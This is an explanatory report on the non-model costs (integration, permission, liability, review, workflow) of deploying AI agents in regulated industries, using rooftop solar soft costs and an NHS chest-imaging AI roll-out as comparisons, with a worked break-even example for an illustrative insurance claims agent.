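# Non-model costs and the deployment of AI agents in regulated industries

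## What are non-model costs, and when does a cost hold deployment back?

Non-model costs are everything an organisation pays to use an AI agent, apart from the computation of the AI model inside it. A hospital, bank or insurer has to connect the agent to records and software, satisfy regulators, pay people to check the output, cover losses from the agent's errors, and change the jobs around it. The model itself is usually billed per token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes.

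The size of non-model costs does not show whether they keep organisations from using more agents, because organisations may accept a large cost but be stopped by a legal rule that costs almost nothing. The same problem arises with rooftop solar power in the United States, where panels became very cheap but installed systems did not.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. A plain chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to the user. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, and the vendor is the company that sells it.

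Definitions of "agent" differ on borderline cases. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* defines an agent as any system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, and reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over longer periods with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria for its catalogue of 30 prominent products. A system had to do most of its task without help, pursue a broad goal through at least three autonomous tool calls, have write access to a computer, and handle new tasks. The index also excludes products built for a single domain, so it would omit a system that only handles insurance claims, even though that system fits the ordinary meaning of "agent".

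Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes an example, Project Nemo, which the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for people whose food spoils in a power cut. Nemo consists of seven agents. One plans the work and another guards data security. Three more check whether the policy covers spoilage, whether there was bad weather, and whether anything suggests fraud. A sixth calculates the payout, and the last writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. Allianz reports that, for claims under 500 Australian dollars, this takes under five minutes after the customer files and that processing and settlement time has fallen by 80%. Nemo is agentic AI under the OECD's distinction, but the seven agents count as one when adding up costs, since the deployer has to build, approve and pay for them together.

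### Regulated industries

In a regulated industry, a business needs permission to operate and answers to a public authority for how it treats customers. Insurance is a typical example. US states license insurers, brokers, agents and adjusters (the people who assess claims), according to an overview by Big "I", an association of independent insurance agencies. States also regulate rates and policy forms, and many require insurers to get approval before changing them.

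Regulators continue to supervise insurers after licensing them. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Market conduct and oversight* describes one team that analyses the market and another that examines companies, both looking at how insurers sell, underwrite and handle claims. If the office cannot resolve a violation informally, it orders an examination. Regulators have begun to extend this supervision to AI, with twelve states piloting a tool to assess how insurers use it in claims, underwriting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

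Regulated firms can also owe customers special duties of care, beyond what an ordinary seller owes a buyer. NAIC's *Private Rights of Action for Unfair Claims Settlement Practices* (2023), a survey by the US association of state insurance regulators, lists a 1988 Alaska case that lets a policyholder sue an insurer for breaching a duty of good faith, on the ground that the two have a special relationship. Medicine, banking, law and transport have similar requirements, such as medical licences, bank examinations and a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

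### The kinds of cost, shown on one claims agent

In this hypothetical example, an insurer's agent reads household claims, checks each one against the policy, and proposes a payment or a denial, which an adjuster then confirms. All figures for the insurer are illustrative.

Integration cost is the cost of connecting the agent to the deployer's data and software, and of testing and securing it there. The claims agent has to read policy records, letters and photographs, and write to the payment system. Allianz, in partnership with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is developing claims agents for motor and health insurance, along with standard connectors to company data and a log of every decision, its rationale and its data source. The connectors and the log are integration work, and the log also serves as evidence for a regulator.

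Permission cost is the money and time spent getting and keeping legal or supervisory approval. For the claims agent, this means paying lawyers to read each state's rules and keeping records that an examiner can inspect. Liability cost is the expected loss from the agent's errors plus the cost of insuring against them. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim may have to pay the claim itself and, where courts recognise the duty of good faith, damages on top. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, written by lawyers at the firm Cohen Ziffer, advises policyholders to demand an insurer's AI training data in court, since software that optimises payouts may strengthen a bad-faith case. The article is advice for one side in litigation, not a record of verdicts, but insurers' lawyers can also take it into account.

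Review cost is the cost of people checking the agent's work. Workflow cost is the cost of changing jobs, procedures and training so that anyone can use that work. For example, the insurer's adjusters used to assess claims and now have to learn to audit them. *What is the true cost of an AI agent* (2026), a guide from the consultancy EY, divides the same costs into seven categories (consumption, platform, infrastructure, governance, workforce, failure and recovery, compliance) but gives no amounts for any of them.

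These costs fall due at different times, which matters more for the decision than their names do.

| Cost | In the illustrative claims case | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tokens for reading a claim and drafting a decision | Per claim |
| Integration | Links to policy and payment systems, security tests, repairs when those systems change | Mostly one-off, some yearly |
| Permission | Legal review, records for examiners | One-off and yearly, plus delay |
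| Liability | Wrong payments and denials; insurance premiums | Per claim; premiums yearly |
| Review | An adjuster's check of each proposal | Per claim |
| Workflow | Retraining, new handling procedures | Mostly one-off |

One-off and yearly costs shrink per claim as the number of claims grows, and per-claim costs do not. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, use a similar split in a theoretical model of firms: integration cost depends on how many connections a firm maintains, while verification and governance depend on how many tasks it runs. (They founded a company that sells software in this field.)

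Delay has a financial cost, though it isn't invoiced. If an agent will be obsolete by a certain date, each month spent waiting for approval leaves one less month to earn back its one-off costs.

Prohibition differs from these other costs because no amount of spending can overcome it, but most rules on AI in insurance stop short of a complete ban. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven US states that passed laws in 2026 on the principle that an algorithm does not get the final word when a health insurer denies cover. Three of those laws were in force by October. Arizona's law gives the final say to a licensed medical professional, according to Becker's *New Arizona law bars AI from final say in denials*. Under rules like these, an agent may still read the file and recommend an outcome, so the laws in effect set a minimum review cost for denials.

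The height of the cost floor depends on how the law is worded. Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have required a qualified professional to analyse the facts of a claim and the terms of the policy independently of any AI system before denying the claim. That person would have repeated most of the agent's work, so the agent would have saved little on denials. The bill passed the Florida House on 5 March 2026 and failed in the Senate eight days later, according to BillSponsor's *Florida House Bill 527* (2026).

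### The deployment condition

An agent pays for itself when its earnings on finished tasks, over its whole period of use, exceed what the deployer spends on setting it up and maintaining it:

n × T × (v − m − h − pL) > F + A × T

On the left, n is the number of tasks a year and T the number of years of use. The bracket is the margin on one task, which is v, the value of a finished task (for a claim, mainly the staff time it frees), minus the model cost m, the review cost h and the expected loss from errors. The expected loss is p, the rate of errors that survive review, times L, the loss per error. On the right, F is the one-off cost and A the yearly upkeep. The error term has a precedent in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), whose formula for the cost of a task adds the chance of failure times the cost of failure to the costs of time and friction.

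Dividing both sides by T and then by the bracket gives the break-even volume, the number of tasks a year above which the agent pays:

n > (F/T + A) / (v − m − h − pL)

The second division is valid only if the bracket is positive. If the agent loses money on each task, more tasks increase the loss and there is no break-even point.

In an illustrative case, a finished claim is worth $20 to the insurer. The model costs $0.50 per claim and review costs $6. One claim in a hundred carries an error that gets past the adjuster, at an average loss of $400, so the expected loss is $4 per claim. The margin is 20 − 0.50 − 6 − 4 = $9.50 per claim. Setting the agent up costs $1.5 million, or $500,000 a year over three years, and upkeep adds $200,000 a year. To cover that $700,000, the insurer needs about 73,700 claims a year. An insurer with 100,000 claims gains $250,000 a year, and one with 50,000 loses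 $225,000.

The same formula accounts for delay. If approval takes a year and the agent still becomes obsolete on the original date, T drops from three to two and the break-even rises to 100,000 claims, even though the bills stay the same.

Of these inputs, only the model cost has much published data behind it. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports tests on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, in which a team at the electronics company OPPO lowered the cost per task from about $0.40 to $0.29. This figure is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, so it includes failed attempts. A long claim file with photographs could cost more than a benchmark question, but $0.50 is a reasonable order of magnitude. The other inputs are invented and would vary a great deal between insurers.

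The condition also simplifies by treating the amount of review as fixed, when a deployer can often choose it. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of freelance work, compares the expected net value of agents alone, agents with human help and humans alone. The agent alone has the highest value on low-value tasks, and human help becomes worthwhile as the stakes rise. By the same reasoning, the illustrative insurer's $6 check is worth its cost only if it removes errors from more than 1.5% of claims, since 1.5% of the $400 cost of an error is $6.

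Meeting the condition does not oblige a firm to deploy now. Anthropic's (2025) *Economic Index* report on how businesses use its models notes that when adoption has fixed costs, firms choose between adopting now and deferring. An insurer that expects set-up to be cheaper next year may sensibly wait, even if the agent would already be profitable.

### Share of cost and the binding constraint

At 100,000 claims a year the illustrative insurer's costs divide as follows.

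| Cost | Dollars a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 50,000 | 3% |
| Review | 600,000 | 34% |
| Errors | 400,000 | 23% |
| One-off cost, spread over three years | 500,000 | 29% |
| Upkeep | 200,000 | 11% |
| Total | 1,750,000 | 100% |

This insurer's agent is already profitable, so cheaper review would raise its profit without changing the insurer's decision to deploy it. The table therefore doesn't rank obstacles to deployment, with review as the largest and the model as the smallest.

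A binding constraint is the limit that would increase deployment if loosened, while loosening others would change little. The idea is familiar from development economics, where Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advised governments against simply attacking their largest distortions first. They point out that a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing by removing the tax if it lacks investors who want to borrow.

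The same is true of the claims agent. If the law forbids it to act, lack of permission holds deployment back, however small the legal budget. For an insurer with 72,000 claims, the model cost holds deployment back, even though it is the smallest cost in the table, because a free model would lower the break-even point to 70,000 claims. At 50,000 claims, a free model would close only $25,000 of a $225,000 gap, and the main obstacle is having too few claims to cover the set-up cost.

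Some evidence suggests that the price of the model seldom limits deployment. Anthropic studied a million records of business use from August 2025 and found that, among otherwise similar tasks, a 10% lower cost went with only about 3% more use. The company calls this finding preliminary. It comes from comparing tasks at a single point in time, which is weaker evidence than tracking use as a price falls, and Anthropic sells the models. Anthropic also suggests that price might matter so little because a missing capability, data the firm cannot access or a lack of approval could each block a task on its own.

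### Two rival claims

One claim is that non-model costs determine how fast agents spread. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that technologies spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, and even more slowly where errors are dangerous. Their historical example is electricity, which did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and work processes around it.

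The other claim is that the models' limits set the pace of deployment. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called talk of slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that the tasks in a job differ between people and from day to day, and that no predefined set of skills covers them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using an economic model in which accuracy is the binding constraint. In the model, accuracy gets steeply more expensive as it nears perfection, so firms often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. The paper's estimates come from computer vision, and it extends the argument to language models by analogy.

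Neither camp relies on a single explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a gap between capability (what a model can do at its best) and reliability (how consistently it does it) has been a major barrier to useful agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative"* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, raises both problems, stating that agents are only as useful as their access to outside systems and internal data, and that adoption may stall without confidence in their reliability.

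Costly checking may not slow deployment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive, firms will deploy agents without checking their work and let hidden risks accumulate. That would be illegal where a statute requires a human decision, as in several US states for health-insurance denials.

Much of the disagreement is about two terms in the deployment condition, review cost and the expected loss from errors. Both count as non-model costs because neither is on the token bill, but both depend on how reliable the model is. An adjuster may have to reread every claim because the agent still makes mistakes, but if a statute requires the rereading, the adjuster is needed even after the mistakes stop.

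Cases where either the models or the non-model costs change, but not both, can distinguish the claims. If the models' limits set the pace of deployment, a more reliable model should quickly bring new deployments, including at insurers and hospitals that have changed nothing else. If non-model costs set the pace, deployment should barely increase until those organisations have rebuilt their systems or the rules have changed.

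## What happened to the price of solar power when panels became cheap?

Rooftop solar power became much cheaper in the United States, though not nearly as cheap as its panels. Installed prices have fallen by 70 to 80% over two decades after inflation, according to *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025), a data set on about 4.9 million systems from Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory. The median home system installed in 2024 cost $4.0 per watt of capacity before tax credits. NLR, the federal renewable-energy laboratory, uses a panel price of $0.39 a watt for that year, or about a tenth of the total, so a homeowner who got the panels free would still have paid around 90% of the price.

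### How much of the price is soft?

Soft costs are all the costs of a solar system other than hardware. The U.S. Department of Energy counts permits, financing, installation, finding customers, paying suppliers and the solar company's profit as soft costs. The hardware consists of the panels, the racks and wiring, and the inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into the alternating current a house uses.

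The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, now NLR) interviewed 55 installers about home systems built in the first half of 2012. It estimated that soft costs made up 64% of the price, up from 50% in its previous study, which used 2010 data (*NREL reports soft costs now largest piece of solar installation total cost*, 2013). The largest soft costs were supply-chain costs ($0.61 a watt), installation labour ($0.55), finding customers ($0.48) and company overhead ($0.47).

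Some of the rise from 50% to 64% came from a change in method, because the second study modelled leased systems and counted business costs that the first had not measured. Cheaper hardware also raises the soft share, even if spending on soft costs such as permits and sales stays the same. If hardware and soft costs are each $3 a watt, the soft share is 50%. If hardware then drops to $1.50, the soft share rises to 67%.

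The soft-cost share also depends on the definition. The Solar Energy Industries Association, a US trade group, puts it at 65%. EnergySage, an online marketplace for installers' quotes, puts equipment and labour together at 55% of the price, soft costs at 28% and profit at 17%. The Energy Department counts labour and profit as soft costs, and by that definition EnergySage's soft share would be more than 45%. Berkeley Lab's figure for home systems is roughly 80%, but it subtracts only panels and inverters from the median price, so its figure includes racks and wiring.

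Estimates of the price itself differ almost as much. Powers, Sekera and Woolfolk (2025), in *Local Solar*, collected US figures that run from $2.53 to $4.20 a watt. Some are models of what a system should cost, and others are prices that customers or installers reported. Berkeley Lab's figures, at the top of the range, include the lender fees that installers add to the price of systems bought with loans. In 2024 the median system bought with a loan cost $4.7 a watt and the median cash purchase $3.5. That gap was $0.6 in 2017, so borrowing seems to have become a larger soft cost while panels got cheaper, although Berkeley Lab cautions that fees don't account for all of the difference.

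Installed prices changed by about $0.1 a watt or less from 2023 to 2024. Panel prices fell 30% in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by pv magazine (2025). A 30% fall to $0.39 a watt is a drop of about $0.17 a watt, or 4% of the price of a median home system, so even a steep fall in panel prices can now save homeowners only a little.

Soft costs have also fallen, however. Berkeley Lab attributes most of the decline in prices up to 2014 to cheaper panels, and most of the slower decline since then, $0.1 to $0.2 a watt each year, to soft costs and hardware other than panels and inverters. EnergySage, by contrast, mainly credits cheaper equipment for the fall in its average quote from more than $3.75 a watt in late 2014 to about $2.50 heading into 2025. Berkeley Lab's explanation is better supported, because the lab subtracts price indices for panels and inverters from the prices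 owners paid.

Larger buyers pay less per watt. In 2024 the median price was $4.0 a watt for homes, $3.2 for other buildings with systems up to 100 kilowatts, and $2.4 for non-residential systems above that size. Panel efficiency was similar in all three groups. A sales visit or a permit application costs about the same for a small roof as for a warehouse, but the warehouse's cost is spread over many more watts. Similarly, the illustrative insurer's one-off costs per claim fall as the number of claims grows.

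### Why Germans paid half as much

In 2012, the median home solar system cost $5.29 a watt in the United States and $2.59 in Germany, according to *An Analysis of Residential PV System Price Differences* (Seel, Barbose and Wiser, 2014). The difference came to about $14,000 on a 5-kilowatt system.

In 2005, solar systems cost about the same in Germany and the United States, around $8.60 a watt. Panel prices hardly changed from then until 2008, yet by 2009 the system price had fallen to $4.82 in Germany and only to $8.03 in the United States. Panel prices can't explain this gap, because it opened while they were nearly flat and installers in both countries paid nearly the same for panels.

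To find out what did explain it, Seel and colleagues adapted a questionnaire that NREL had used with American installers and sent it to more than 300 German ones. Twenty-four replied, and together they had installed 2,056 home systems in 2011. For some activities, the researchers asked how much the firm spent per year. For others, they asked for the hours per installation and multiplied them by wages. Installers reported surprisingly few hours of installation work, probably because some had misunderstood the term "man-hours", so the researchers ran a second survey on that question alone and got 41 replies.

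They then added up the price of a system in each country item by item. The 2011 average was $6.19 a watt in the United States and $3.00 in Germany. The $3.19 difference breaks down as follows.

| Item | Extra cost in the US, dollars per watt |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.01 |
| Inverters | 0.22 |
| Other hardware | 0.24 |
| Installation labour | 0.36 |
| Finding customers and designing systems | 0.62 |
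| Labour for permits, grid connection and inspection | 0.12 |
| Permit fees | 0.09 |
| Sales tax | 0.21 |
| Overhead, profit and other remaining costs | 1.32 |
| Total | 3.19 |

Soft costs account for $2.72, or 85%, of the price gap between the United States and Germany. American crews needed 75 hours of labour per system, compared with 39 for German crews, possibly because more American installations involve drilling through the roof. German installers turned 40% of their sales leads into contracts, compared with 30% in the United States, and got most of their new customers by word of mouth. About one in 32 German households already had solar panels, compared with one in 323 American households.

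German home systems needed no local permit and no inspection by county officials. Paperwork took 5.2 hours there and 22.6 in the United States. Getting from first contact to a working system took 35 days in Germany, while American systems took 126 days from the first application. Lower pay in Germany explains little of the difference. German installation workers cost less per hour, but German sales, design and office staff cost more.

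Fees and paperwork together made up only $0.21 of the gap, or 7%, although permits get a lot of attention in American debates about solar prices. The largest item, $1.32 for overhead and profit, is also the least certain. No detailed national data existed on American installers' overheads and margins, so Seel and colleagues calculated this item by subtracting everything else from the price. It therefore includes any errors in the other American estimates, some of which date from 2010.

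Installers learn by doing, and by early 2013 Germans had installed about two and a half times as much home solar capacity as Americans. Seel and colleagues conclude that this difference in market size explains only 35% of the gap, but they don't set out the calculation. They offer hypotheses for the rest. Germany paid solar owners a guaranteed price for their electricity and regularly cut that price for new systems, which forced installers to get cheaper or lose customers. In the United States the main subsidy, a tax credit, stayed at 30% of the system price, and the savings on electricity bills depended on complicated local rates. American installers may therefore have been able to charge what a system was worth to the buyer, well above their own costs. If so, part of what statistics record as soft cost was profit that competition would have removed.

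### Why Australians pay even less

Powers, Sekera and Woolfolk found that a typical Australian rooftop system cost $0.82 a watt before subsidies, about a third of the lowest US estimate. A third of Australian homes have solar panels, compared with 7% of American homes. The three wrote their comparison for a project that promotes neighbourhood solar networks in the United States, so they have an interest in showing that low prices are possible.

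The low price is attributed mainly to volume. Demand rose after the government introduced a federal subsidy in 2011, so installers could spread their fixed costs over more jobs and spend little on advertising. The subsidy goes to the installer, who takes it off the price, so the customer has no forms to file. Most grid companies approve home systems below a set size, generally 10 kilowatts, more or less automatically. Installers often quote remotely and finish a simple job in a day. Their profit margin is about the same as in the United States, 18% against 17%, but on a much smaller bill.

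Hardware is also cheaper in Australia, partly because the country has no tariffs on imported panels and its wholesalers buy a limited range of models in bulk. The hardware for an American system costs more than an entire Australian system. Soft costs therefore can't account for the whole difference, which makes Australia a less clean comparison than Germany in 2011, where hardware made up only 15% of the price gap with the United States.

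Factors other than a high price can also limit installations. In 2023 California cut what new solar owners earn for electricity they send to the grid, from about $0.40 a kilowatt-hour to two or three cents. Home installations in the state fell by 45% the following year, while system prices nationally were flat. In terms of the deployment condition, the value of the system fell and the costs hardly changed.

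### Better panels made installation cheaper

Adding up hardware and soft costs shows where the money goes but not why a cost changed. To study why, Magdalena Klemun, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik separated cost components, such as the bill for installation labour, from the features that drive them in a 2023 paper in *Nature Energy*. Hardware features are properties of the equipment, such as a panel's efficiency or the material in it. Soft features are properties of the work around it, such as the time an inspection takes or the inspector's wage.

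Klemun describes the researchers' method in HKUST's *Why soft technology matters for the clean energy transition* (2023). They write each cost component as a product of functions of features and collect data on how each feature changed. They then work out how much each change contributed to the fall in each component, and add up each feature's contributions across all the components it affects.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a crew takes an hour to fit one panel, at $40 an hour. Labour costs $0.20 a watt with a 200-watt panel and $0.10 with a 400-watt panel, though the crew works no faster. If the crew also learns to fit a panel in 48 minutes, the cost drops to $0.08. Ordinary accounts would record the whole 12-cent saving as a cut in soft costs. But the better panel multiplied the cost by 0.5 and the faster crew multiplied it by 0.8. On a log scale (ln 0.5 = −0.69, ln 0.8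 = −0.22), the panel accounts for about 76% of the reduction.

Klemun and her co-authors similarly found that solar systems cost about 99% less in 2017 than in 1980, and that improvements in soft features produced only 10 to 15% of that decline. Better hardware features caused nearly 80% of the fall in deployment costs. Panels doubled in efficiency over the period, which cut the cost of a system by 17%, and about 40% of that saving came through lower soft costs, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*. In Berkeley Lab's data, the median panel on American homes rose from 13.0% efficiency in 2003 to 20.9% in 2024, so a roof now needs fewer panels, and therefore less labour and racking, for the same power.

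One reason the researchers give is that most components of a system's cost depend on hardware features, and only a few depend on soft features such as permitting speed. A lighter panel is cheaper to make, ship and lift onto a roof, while faster permitting lowers only the cost of permits. Hardware improvements also spread more easily, because a factory can build a better design into every panel it exports, whereas a well-run permit office lowers costs only in its own town.

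That may be why national differences lasted. Klemun and her colleagues found no major solar market that had high soft costs in 1980 and comparatively low ones in 2017. Most countries that did well in 2017 had also done well in 1980. Costs fell in countries with high soft costs too, mostly because every country was buying the same improving hardware.

Lower soft costs are not always better. Trancik notes that wages are a soft feature, and few people would want to make solar power cheaper by paying installers less. Klemun adds that slower processes can make a system safer or better suited to what the customer wants.

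### Evidence that national gaps close

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, reach a different conclusion using data from a larger set of countries. They find that, worldwide, the cost of panels and the cost of everything else in a solar system have both fallen by about 12% a year.

They also find that countries' non-panel costs converge. In their model, a country whose non-panel cost is above the world average keeps about 85% of that gap (measured in logarithms) from one year to the next, apart from random shocks, so the gap halves in a little over four years. They suggest that countries learn from one another.

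The United States and Germany don't fit this pattern well. In 2012, systems were priced at $5.29 a watt in the United States and $2.59 in Germany. If the gap had shrunk at this rate, American systems would have been about 13% more expensive than German ones by 2023. Powers and colleagues put the German price at $1.52 to $1.69 a watt, so even the lowest American estimate, $2.53, is about 50% to 66% higher. This check is rough because it applies a model of non-panel costs to whole prices, but the difference from the predicted 13% is large.

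The type of project probably explains much of the disagreement. Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute the falling costs to solar farms, which are easy to build and keep getting larger, and their average cost across countries in 2022 was about $0.99 a watt, far below that of any American rooftop system. Solar farm builders can standardise their work over thousands of identical panels, while home installers deal with a new roof, a new customer and often a new permit office each time. Soft costs seem to fall on large, uniform projects and stay high on small, varied ones.

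Wind power did worse than solar. Turbines got about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind project have not fallen in nearly three decades of data. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that the larger turbines that made wind power cheaper were also harder to install, which cancelled out what installers had learned. They expect the cost of wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar keeps getting cheaper.

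### What automated permits changed

In 2021 NREL launched SolarAPP+, a web portal that automates permits for home solar systems. An installer enters the details of a system, and the software checks them against building and electrical codes and issues a permit immediately if the system complies. The portal is free for local permit offices.

*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) compared projects that went through the portal with others in the same places. The median wait for a conventional permit was 7 business days, and SolarAPP+ reduced it to zero. From application to final inspection, the median project took 33 business days with SolarAPP+ and 47.5 without. The comparison doesn't control for differences between installers, and those who use the portal may have been faster to begin with.

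They also estimate that permit offices saved about 15,400 hours of staff time in 2023. This is the middle of a range from 9,080 to 21,790 hours, which assumes that a manual review takes 25 to 60 minutes. For 2024, NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026) gives savings of 12 business days per project and 18,400 staff hours over 37,393 permits, or about half an hour per permit.

Nobody has shown that customers paid less as a result. Cook and colleagues estimate that SolarAPP+ reduced installation costs by 2 to 13%, or $300 to $2,100 per system, but they based this on assumptions, not observed prices. The main assumption is that an installer's permitting costs fall by the same 31% as the time from application to inspection. The range is wide because an industry estimate puts those costs at $0.13 a watt counting only work on the project itself, and at about $1 a watt including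 indirect costs such as learning each town's rules.

National prices couldn't settle the question either. Home and business owners installed roughly 540,000 systems in 2024, based on Berkeley Lab's count and the share of the market it covers, and SolarAPP+ handled about 7% as many permits. Even a 13% saving on the systems with those permits would have lowered the national average price by less than 1%.

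Permit offices took a median of 505 days to go from first contact with NREL to a trial of SolarAPP+, and another 69 to reach full use, even though the software was free. NREL recorded 215 offices that had looked into the portal and delayed adopting it. They most often cited trouble connecting it to their existing permit software, followed by payment processing and conflicts with local codes. Of the 97 offices that had fully adopted it by the end of 2023, more than 70 did so in the last months of that year, largely because California had begun to require automated permits. Price evidently did not cause the delays, and for many offices the change in the law did more to prompt adoption than the software's benefits had.

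### Three predictions for AI agents

If AI agents follow the course of rooftop solar, three things should happen that researchers can check.

Non-model costs should make up a growing share of what deployers pay as models get cheaper. That share is already 97% for the illustrative insurer, so a better test is how much total cost falls when the model's price does. Halving the model's price would cut the insurer's total cost by only 1.4%. A rising share would not prove that non-model costs are hard to reduce, because the soft share of solar prices can rise even while soft costs fall. The prediction of a growing non-model share would fail if cheaper models led deployers to use so much more computation that the model's share grew. Similarly, the typical American rooftop solar system got bigger as panels improved.

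The cost of deploying an agent should continue to differ between places and organisations, even though everyone can buy the same models. Researchers could test this by recording the cost of deploying one agent in several states or hospitals, then measuring it again a few years later. If these costs follow the pattern of solar farms, the gaps should roughly halve in four years. If they follow the pattern of home solar in the United States and Germany, most of the gap should remain, and the places that were cheap at the start should still be cheap.

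Better models should lower some non-model costs but not others, depending on what determines each cost. The insurer's $6 review, for instance, could be nine minutes of an adjuster's time at $40 an hour. A more reliable agent might halve the cost by cutting the review to four and a half minutes, but it would not change the adjuster's wage or shorten a review that the law prescribes. The solar analogy is limited because an AI model can write some of the software that connects it to a deployer's systems, whereas a panel cannot install itself. Integration may therefore get cheaper faster than installation did, but evidence from AI is needed to establish whether it has.

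## How much of an agent's cost is the model, and how much is connecting it?

Researchers who study AI agents have no record of finished systems comparable to the one solar researchers use. Solar researchers can calculate non-panel costs by subtracting the price of the panels from the price of a finished system. For agents, token prices are public, but much of the cost of connecting an agent at a hospital or bank is staff time, which often goes unrecorded. The best evidence on integration costs comes from detailed studies of individual roll-outs, while the evidence on model spending comes from payment records and surveys.

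### A late roll-out in English hospitals

In 2023 NHS England, which leads England's public health service, put £21 million into AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. The tools mark possible signs of cancer and other conditions, and most also move urgent scans up the queue. A clinician reads each scan before looking at the AI's reading. The tools analyse images and leave the decisions to staff, so they are not agents, but they had to connect to the same records and software that a hospital agent would use.

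In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), a team led from University College London, studied the roll-out as it happened. They held 51 interviews with hospital staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They covered ten of the twelve regional networks through which the trusts bought the tools, and looked closely at six trusts in three of those networks. One of the two missing networks was having serious trouble with its roll-out and felt it had no time to take part, so the sample may understate the difficulties.

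NHS England expected networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools that December. The first trusts started in spring 2024. By November 2024 the tools were in use at 24 of the 66 trusts, and by June 2025 at 43. The three networks that the team studied closely had these dates:

| Network | Contract signed | First clinical use | Contract late by | First use late by |
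|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | March 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Second | May 2024 | July 2024 | 6 months | 7 months |
| Third | September 2024 | January 2025 | 10 months | 13 months |

The three networks started using the tools a combined 29 months late. Late contracts account for 20 of those months, which arose while the networks were still buying the tools.

Buying was slow for several reasons. Each network received between four and nine bids and had to assemble a panel of radiologists, IT staff and others to score them. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and some suppliers ignored the network's description of its local IT set-up. Only two of the sixteen bidders won, and every network then had to answer losing suppliers, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign for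 their trusts, so either one trust signed and the others agreed to follow, or each trust did its own contracting. All of this competed with clinical work during a busy winter.

The roll-out is a useful test because some common obstacles had already been removed. The government was paying, and suppliers could bid only after showing that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity. In Ramsay and colleagues' account, staff time, local procedures and IT systems caused the delays, and the accuracy of the tools played little part. However, the delays prevented the researchers from studying how well the tools worked in daily use.

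### The work of connecting an agent

The illustrative claims agent needs files that an insurer may keep in several separate systems. Hospitals have the same problem. When NHS England asked each trust for figures on its chest imaging before the AI arrived, seven of the ten networks struggled to produce them quickly, partly because some measures required linking data from several systems.

Hospitals and banks also face limits on sending records to an outside vendor. An organisation whose data cannot leave the building has to run the model on its own computers. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) examine this arrangement for engineering firms in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*. They point out that models hosted on site are smaller than the largest cloud models and may fail more often on demanding tasks, and that each failed run adds to the cost of getting a successful one. Limits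 on sharing data can therefore raise the model cost.

Old software also adds to the cost of connecting an agent. Hospital radiology depends on one system for appointments and reports and another for images. English trusts had bought these from different suppliers, so engineers often had to repeat the same integration in each trust. One network had already standardised its systems and could do much of the work once. Another moved its trusts to a common image store during the programme, which delayed the AI tools but could make the next tool easier to install. In such cases the cost of the first AI project includes an overdue IT upgrade, which makes AI look more expensive than it is.

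Banks and insurers have a similar problem when their core systems are decades old and have no interface for other software to send them instructions. Either the IT department builds one, or the agent operates the screens as an employee would, which is slower and can fail when a screen changes.

An agent that acts also needs an identity and a set of permissions. The claims agent should be able to read a file and propose a payment, but not release the money. Costa (2026) argues in *The Deployment Wall* that a system that ignores who may see which records is unfit for a regulated firm, however capable its model. Costa also cites evidence that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, which lets an employer control all of a worker's logins from one place.

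Hospitals can struggle to fix this. At one English site, the diagnostics software did not give staff individual access, so managers could not limit the AI tool to people trained to use it. They kept a written training log instead, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. A hospital that cannot set permissions for each person will also find it hard to give an agent narrower permissions than its staff have.

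Security review was slow in England mostly because each trust did its own, with its own forms and committees for data protection and patient safety. Many trusts would not or could not process paperwork in another trust's format, and some committees met rarely. When one trust's safety officer joined a project meeting to go through the hazard documents, approval came faster, so part of the delay was time spent waiting rather than working.

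In a bank, the number of reviews also depends on the number of models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, 81% of which used three or more model families. Each additional vendor requires its own security review and data-use agreement. In US finance, each outside model family may also need a review under the rules on model risk, which is the risk of losses from relying on a faulty model.

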